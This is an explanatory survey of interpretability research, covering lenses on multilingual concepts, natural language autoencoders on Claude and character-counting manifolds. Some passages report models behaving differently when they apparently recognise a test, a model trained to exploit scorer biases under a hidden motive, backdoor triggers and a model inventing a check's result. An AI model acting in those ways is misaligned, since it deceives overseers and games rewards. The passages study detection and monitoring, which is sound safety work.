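A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the concept of a flower and the second represents language, with negative values for English and positive ones for Chinese. Let the direction for "flower" be (0.9, −0.4) and the one for 花 be (0.5, 0.9). The state (5, 0) contains the concept and no language at all, yet the lens scores are

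flower: 5 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.4) = 4.5

花: 5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9 = 2.5

so "flower" is about seven times as likely. If the later layers add (0, 3), the scores become 3.3 and 5.2, and the Chinese word wins. The lens shows English followed by Chinese, although the model never translated anything from English.

### Putting a book in place of a lemon

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a concept and its language are separate in this way. They ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts, one translating "book" from German to Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. Then they copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

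When the researchers copied at any of the first 12 layers, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". When they copied at roughly layers 12 to 16, it gave the Italian for "lemon", and at later layers it gave the Italian for "book". The model evidently determined the output language several layers before the concept reached that position, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

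This result still allowed for a separate version of "book" in each language, so they tried averaging. They took activations for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation is a concept plus a language, then

average = book + (German + Dutch + Chinese + Spanish + Russian) / 5

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the model gave the Chinese for "book" with a higher probability than when the researchers used a single source prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement. The main result also held in other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to handle many languages.

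This is good evidence that the languages share a representation of "book", but it doesn't show that the shared representation is neutral. If the early layers turned all five words into an English "book", averaging would work just as well. The words were also simple, mostly names of things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues say they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

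### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their key decisions in a space centered on English. They had four open models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, but only 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four.

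The English words were mostly nouns and verbs. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens gave English words before "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not before "du" or "le". A model that composed a whole sentence in English and then translated it would presumably need the small words in English too. These results fit the weaker claim that the model picks the main content words in something close to English.

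The researchers also tried to steer the models toward a topic. For example, one can subtract the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love" and add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes. Vectors made from English text generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the models represented all languages in one universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

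That argument counts against a perfectly language-neutral concept space, but the English-biased concepts that Wendler and colleagues proposed could produce the same result. English vectors might also be cleaner because a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more accurately. Vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, as expected if they shared a concept and differed in a language component.

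### Swapping "big" for "long" in a Chinese prompt

The Jacobian lens also finds English words in Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Claude answered 大 ("big"), and in the middle layers the lens gave the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer.

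As in the spider experiment, the researchers then replaced the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". Claude's answer changed to 长 ("long"), still in Chinese. They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and keeps a separate record of the language it should answer in.

The swap shows that the English vectors pick out something the model uses to find its answer. But a swap of English vectors could succeed even if the activation contained no English. Suppose three numbers represent bigness, length and language, with English again negative. Let "big" be (1, 0, −0.5) and "long" be (0, 1, −0.5). Swapping them adds a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

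long − big = (−1, 1, 0)

The language parts cancel. For the state (3, 0, 0), which has the concept "big" and no language, the multiple is 3, and the swap gives (0, 3, 0). The concept is now "long", which the later layers can express in Chinese as before.

Neel Nanda makes a similar point in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda expects the English and Chinese vectors for a word to be quite similar and to differ mostly by a vector for the language. The review also gives a more mundane reason why English tokens might rank highest. They are more frequent, so their vectors may be longer, and longer vectors produce more extreme scores in both directions. A list of top tokens shows only the high scores. If two tokens both score 3 and we make one vector 50% longer, its score rises to 4.5, which makes that token about 4.5 times as likely as the other.

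Length alone can't explain why the lens shows "big" rather than some other common English word, but it could explain why "big" ranks above 大. Nanda still thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that Claude represents things in English by default, and guesses that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

### Models trained on other languages

If the English readings come from the training text, a different mix of languages should change them. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared Llama 2 with two models built for Japanese. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, included Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which had a fairly balanced mix. Both teams used the logit lens:

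| Model | Training text | Language of the middle-layer readings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2's, then more text that was 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | Japanese or English, depending on the output language |
| Baichuan-2 | mainly Chinese | Chinese, even for English text |
| BLOOM | fairly balanced | none clearly |

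LLM-jp's readings leaned toward Japanese when it answered in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, and toward English when it answered in French.

In BLOOM, the most revealing case, Wu and colleagues found that the top tokens for the middle layers were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But the model's activations for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were still more alike than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The two languages shared a representation that didn't appear as words through the lens, so someone using only the lens might have concluded that those layers held nothing meaningful.

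Models can also share features across languages without training on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They found features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers responded to the widest range of languages, and this was equally true of the model trained without English.

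Particular languages may still shape the shared space. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with models that had also learned one of eight other languages. It reports that the second language changed how the models arranged English concepts, and that this change was larger than the difference between English-only training runs. Training text therefore affects a model's concepts as well as the words a lens shows for them.

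Zhong and colleagues saw a possible effect of this internal language on answers when they asked a few culture-dependent questions, such as which month the school year starts in Japan (April). The middle layers first favored answers from the culture of the language that appeared there, and later layers shifted toward the right one. A neutral concept with an English label shouldn't favor one culture's answer. But a model trained mostly on English text has also read more about schools in English-speaking countries, so it could favor their calendar without using English to process the question.

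### Three readings of the same activation

The method matters as well as the model. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a third method to the same activations in models with different training mixes. The third method didn't use output tokens. It learned which region of activation space each language's text usually occupies, then estimated which region a new activation belonged to.

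The logit lens showed the most English. The other two methods favored the languages of the task, though for the tuned lens its training may again be the reason. The methods disagreed especially strongly in Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English in layers where the third method already favored the language of the prompt. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the main models, all three methods showed little English in the late layers.

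Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody has an independent record of what language, if any, a model is using. An activation can lie among the activations for French text even when the word closest to it is English. So the question "does it think in English?" may have no single answer until someone specifies what would count as thinking in a language.

The English word in a reading can still be a good guide to the concept, since the antonym swap worked. The fact that the word is English is much weaker evidence about how the model reasons, because the same concept might appear as a Chinese word in Baichuan-2 and as a meaningless symbol in BLOOM. Someone who searches only for English words will miss more in models with other training mixes, and even recognizing the language can be difficult. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found many apparently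 Chinese tokens inside Qwen-3, but Japanese uses many of the same characters, so the tokens alone couldn't show which language they belonged to.

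## Natural language autoencoders: describing Claude's activations in sentences

A list of tokens can't show how the tokens relate to one another, so several research groups have tried to get language models to describe activations in sentences.

The simplest approach needs no training. In Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted an activation into a prompt and let the model complete the text. Pan and colleagues' LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers already know the right answers because the activations come from conversations in which the assistant had instructions, such as to talk about quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that first training them to reproduce the text that led to an activation improves them.

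Oracles can be trained only on questions whose answers are already known, and the wording of a question can suggest a reply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. When asked about an assistant's answer on bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave the irrelevant reply that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

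In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA learns by rebuilding activations, but its middle step is English text instead of a list of feature strengths.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of one token in this prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

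The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description but not the activation. To estimate the original activation, it multiplies its own vector at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector.

For an activation h and a description z, training reduces the average squared distance between h and the reconstructor's guess R(z):

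loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it every time gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14. The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstructor.

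The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which small changes to its weights move each guess closer to the target. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning instead, because it writes words, and a word can't change by a small amount. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor makes a guess from each. Training then makes the descriptions that led to better guesses more likely.

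In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activations at the line break, before it had written anything, included "A hopping, hungry rabbit". The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

### Where the English comes from

The loss does not depend on whether a person can read the description. The reconstructions could be excellent even if the two copies used "plum plum seven" to describe a state about rabbits and a similarly arbitrary phrase for every other state. The descriptions are in readable English because of how the researchers set up the training.

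Both copies start from a model that has already learned to read and write human text, but the verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. To prepare the copies, the researchers cut off texts at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize each text up to the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

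This stage alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the final descriptions contain a good deal of information that the practice summaries didn't.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as comparing the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the practice stage. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as does the tuned lens.

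In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE increased, so the reconstructor could evidently use text that no person could read.

The summaries also influence what people find in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Opus 4.5 were "deliberately" leading, because they asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text was cut off. They also told it to finish with a point about the end of the text. The last passage of the rabbit description begins with "Final token", but this wording reflects the instructions to Opus 4.5, so it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 was paying special attention to its final token.

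### Looking for hidden codes

Even fluent English can contain a code. For instance, the reconstructor might use information in the order of the passages that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by altering the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE would have fallen much more if the reconstructor had relied on a code in the exact wording or order.

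Two other alterations did reduce the FVE substantially: rewriting the description to make it coherent, and cutting it to two or three sentences. The researchers don't regard this as clear evidence of a code, because both alterations remove information. But the coherent version leaves out contradictory claims, so the reconstructor may be making some use of claims that can't all be true.

The writing also got steadily worse during training, which rewarded accurate reconstructions but not good prose. The rabbit description includes the line "He picked up the carrot, it's what he'd eat it". The researchers think the text would probably turn into a code with enough further training, although they haven't seen this happen.

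Another shortcut would be for the verbalizer to copy the input. The reconstructor is made from the model's own early layers, so the original text would be an almost ideal description. The verbalizer can't copy everything, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

An NLA can earn much of a good score by quoting the most recent words of the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B. One of the paper's NLAs received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8.

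Copying can't explain everything, though. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of one model read the same text. Each version had learned to conceal a different secret word, and the descriptions of their activations gave three different answers, even though the verbalizer had been trained only on the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly retrained versions of a model.

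### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, fluent statements that the activation or its context doesn't support. The rabbit description, for example, quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), points out that anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch.

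Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text, to find out which claims are more reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty as the subject but name a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most of the false claims were related to the subject.

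The researchers also found that claims were more likely to be true when they had appeared in the descriptions for preceding tokens. Repetition doesn't prove a claim, because neighboring activations can be similar enough that the verbalizer makes the same mistake on each.

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the FVE about doubled. When the researchers deleted single claims, losing a true one hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. This difference could have led training to favor true claims, but it was noisy and apparently too weak to do so.

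Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each description from 1 to 9 for how well its claims matched the text and its likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language program's event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. An ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward described it only as an "academic event or presentation announcement".

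Using the reward only for a short final phase worked better. Accuracy improved substantially and the text became only slightly vaguer, although the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. The scoring instructions told Opus 4.8 to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. The reward therefore doesn't directly improve those claims, which readers can't check either.

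### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation involving self-harm, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka but wrote entirely in English.

The mention of vodka does not seem to explain why the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". According to the descriptions, the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was really Russian.

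Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted the references to languages in the descriptions of each. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, long before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. So the verbalizer wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random.

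This led the researchers to suspect that someone preparing the training data had translated foreign-language prompts into English but forgotten to translate the replies. A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect traces of another language in a user's English and reply in that language. When the researchers looked, they found training data like this.

The discovery is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA. It supports the idea that the model had learned to infer a user's "real" language from subtle clues. It gives less support to the wording of the descriptions, since a simpler learned association between certain turns of phrase and Russian replies could have had the same effect. (Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be the most direct test of whether they caused the switching.)

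A single-token readout might also have given "Russian", but someone would still have had to guess that it referred to the user's first language. An activation oracle could have confirmed that guess only if someone had thought to ask. The researchers say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that everything in a description is true. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, not an account of what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. If so, the second could be true, false or missing without much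 effect on the score.

A small calculation shows how little a false claim might cost. Suppose activations have two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the model represents the user's statement as true or false. If all combinations are equally common, the variance is 10² + 1² = 101. Now suppose the verbalizer always gets the topic right but picks "true" or "false" at random. The reconstructor learns to ignore that word and guess 0 for the second number, which gives a squared error of 1. The FVE is

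1 − 1/101 ≈ 0.99

even though the claim about what the model represents is wrong half the time.

If the verbalizer always wrote "true" for false and "false" for true, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the FVE would be 1. The tests for hidden codes wouldn't detect this, because a French translation would preserve the swap. Such a swap is unlikely because the verbalizer starts from ordinary English, but the loss does nothing to prevent it.

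Bazzani and Mossing found that better reconstructions don't always come with more useful descriptions. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to answer math problems without writing out any steps. A judge checked whether descriptions of the activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as a particular formula. The descriptions improved early in training and then got worse, while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer may have dropped information about techniques in favor of information that helped the reconstructor more.

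The best evidence that descriptions can be right about what an activation does comes from interventions. In the rabbit description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the researchers reported a success rate of only about half, and some of the new lines made little sense.

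This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", a problem that another experiment avoided. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The resulting push made odd answers much more common, even though the edit changed only words about reward.

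Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice. They question whether the state is a belief about rewards, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, because a representation of the instructions could respond to the same intervention in the same way. In any case, the evidence for the description came from the model's changed behavior, not from the reconstruction score.

This kind of check is harder when nobody can observe what the description is about. Anthropic reports that for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 knew it was taking a test, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The rate also fell, or at least didn't rise, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. The NLA is clearly detecting something related to tests, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represents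 artificial-looking prompts would show the same pattern, whether or not the model suspected a test.

### From audits to monitors

Anthropic nevertheless finds NLAs useful for investigating its models. In one exercise, a Claude model acting as an auditor tried to uncover the hidden motive of another Claude model, which researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

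*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a related goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which is to monitor models for misaligned behavior that doesn't show in what they write. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

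The computation NLAs require limits how far they can serve this purpose. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text would reduce the number of descriptions, but it can hide concepts that are present at only a few tokens. In an average over 64 tokens, a concept present at only one falls to 1/64 of its strength, while a concept present at all of them keeps its full strength and unrelated details tend to cancel out.

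Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects in Qwen3-8B. Secret words showed up mostly at the start of a reply, and averaging made them harder to recover. When the model made up information, such as the result of a check it couldn't carry out, signs of this were spread over the whole made-up passage. Averaging helped in this case until the averaged stretch of text became longer than the passage.

### What may not go into words

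Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning a model can't express it in language even though its activations contain it. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it. They don't know how much this limits NLAs, though it hasn't been an obvious obstacle in their audits.

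Information in a model's activations may be verbalizable even if the model fails to answer a direct question about it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays and asked for the writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. They also asked it using only NLA descriptions of its activations on the same essays. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the essays. The same was true when it guessed the age of a blog's author or the period in which a book was written. Qwen's activations contained clues that it didn't use when answering directly, but a trained verbalizer could put them into words.

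What a description leaves out is also hard to interpret. The missing 20–40% of the variance could include information that can't be put into words, but it could equally include ordinary details that didn't fit into a few short passages. Omissions also depend on the layer. In the model with the hidden motive, an NLA trained just before the middle layer produced terms for the scoring system's biases, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up did not. Their descriptions often included specific biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

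Some information remained difficult to extract. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong answer, then used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds didn't improve the results, and neither did giving the verbalizer activations from many layers. They suspect that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the mark, so the verbalizer may have nothing more to describe.

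## Counting and adding: representations without a word of their own

A language model also keeps track of things that have no obvious word, such as how far along a line of text it is. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts them well has to predict where the line breaks fall. People can see when they are running out of space, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths.

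Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, printed in full in the paper's 2026 archival version, lines can have up to 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. In a matching text about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

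To get this right, the model has to estimate the number of characters so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word, none of which is written in the text.

### Ten features along a curve

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. Haiku adapted to every width by the third line.

In the early layers, ten features each responded to a range of character counts. Two were active on the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The ranges grew wider at higher counts, much as people's sense of quantity gets less precise for larger numbers.

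Because the ranges overlap, ten features can distinguish far more than ten counts. Suppose one feature peaks at 45 and the next at 55, and each fades evenly to zero at the other's peak. At a count of 47, their strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, and

0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 55 = 47

To see the shape behind these features, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, a bit like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The features tile this curve, meaning that each covers one stretch of it, and mixtures of neighboring features reproduce the curve closely. (A "manifold" is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.)

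A simpler test would have missed the curve. A linear formula predicted the count almost perfectly from the activations after layer 1, explaining 98.5% of the variance. This fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction, because a curve can also rise steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does.

Because the curve twists, it keeps neighboring counts apart with vectors of similar length and needs only a few dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or require some very long vectors. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

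Haiku estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, whereas a person would count one letter at a time. The attention heads in its first layer, which work in parallel, multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The next layer refines the estimate. Even so, classifiers trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters.

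### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of a finished line at the newline token that ends it. An attention head can compare this width with the current count, because it scores each earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token by a vector from the earlier one.

A circle is enough to show the idea. Suppose each character moves a vector 2 degrees around the circle, for counts and widths alike, and the head turns the count vector forward by another 10 degrees before comparing. If all the vectors have length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

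score = cos(2° × width − 2° × count − 10°)

| Count | Width | Characters left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | cos 50° = 0.64 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | cos 0° = 1 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | cos 100° = −0.17 |

This head responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the line width. If the count and the width were positions on a straight line, the head could only multiply them. The last row (45 × 100) would then score higher than the second (45 × 50), even though it has far more space left.

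Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this with the real, more complicated curves. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. Near the end of the model, the vectors for the remaining space and for the length of the next word are almost perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at identifying where line breaks belonged, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

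To check whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's six dimensions from an early layer. This had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. Then, in the aluminum text, they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the averages for other counts. Changing those six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku started a new line.

The researchers also used their account to create a kind of optical illusion. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in files that list changes to computer code they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, where it has no meaning, drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 79% before the change. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. A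 few caused serious disruption, and most of those were also related to code or separators, such as ">>" and "||".

### What examples and tokens would have shown

Before they ran the features on text with known widths, the researchers had looked through the passages that activated them. They saw dozens of features that were vaguely about newlines but couldn't tell them apart. A reader would have to count the characters before each active token to notice the pattern.

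Automated labels have the same problem. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open models and found similar curves in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. One SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B was most active about 62 characters into a line. The automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but left out the features' role in tracking position.

T-Tech also found that the skill depends on more than a model's size. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410M, a much smaller model. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from how much text with fixed-width lines each model saw in training.

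Vocabulary projection would have revealed part of the mechanism. Some of Haiku's late features promote the newline token above all others and make long words less likely, so a list of their top tokens would show that the model is about to break the line. The list would not show the count behind the line break, because the model uses the count to choose between a word and a newline and need not be preparing to output a number.

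### Number words that appear on request

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this directly with the J-lens, which ranks tokens by how much an activation generally raises the chance of saying them. The researchers gave Claude eleven short passages with wrapped lines and set three tasks for each. They also swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

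| Task | Positions with number words in the readings | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with the same wrapping | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length in characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across the eleven passages. Claude did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. Number words almost never appeared in the readings when Claude wrapped lines, appeared fairly often when it had to report the length, and appeared most often when it had to find the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks.

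Claude never writes a number in the first-letter task, so the number words in the readings can't just be preparation for writing one. This experiment differs from the one with Spanish passages, where the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings even when the model didn't need it.

An instruction can have the same effect as a question. When the researchers told Claude to silently count the characters in each line, "forty" appeared in the readings after a line of 40 characters, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The spread would fit a rough count like Haiku's, but the cause may also be that the vectors for nearby numbers are similar.

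The paper compares the line-wrapping result to blindsight, a condition in which people with certain brain damage can guess where an object is even though they report not seeing it. Claude likewise used the line length without representing it in the form it uses for reports.

A simpler possibility is that the swap came too late. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts in its first few layers, where J-lens readings are mostly meaningless. If newer Claude models do the same, swapping number words in the middle layers might not affect a comparison the model has already made. Either way, the J-lens alone would have given no sign that the model was tracking line length.

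### Adding by rotation

A few years earlier, researchers had found that a network can also use circles to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

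The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, we start with the cosine and sine of each angle:

9 is 270°, which gives (0, −1)

5 is 150°, which gives (−0.87, 0.5)

Two rules from trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

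sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The model doesn't need to subtract 12, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same point on the circle. To choose an answer, it scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the sum. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbor 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

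With 113 hours, neighbors are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score barely higher than they do. The network therefore uses five circles at once, on which each hour covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. On the first of these circles, an answer off by 1 scores only 0.71. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 there, because eight steps make almost a full turn, but it scores −0.99 on the second circle. If we add the scores from all five circles with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the one off by 8 gets about 1.4.

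Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* notes that other training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same task.

Language models that learned from ordinary text seem to do something similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that all three models represent a number a by a mixture of nine quantities:

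a itself, plus cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this a generalized helix because it combines circles with a straight line. The circle for T = 10 goes around once every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. For 27 + 48, the angles on the T = 10 circle are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the T = 100 circle, 97.2° and 172.8° add up to 270°, which represents 75.

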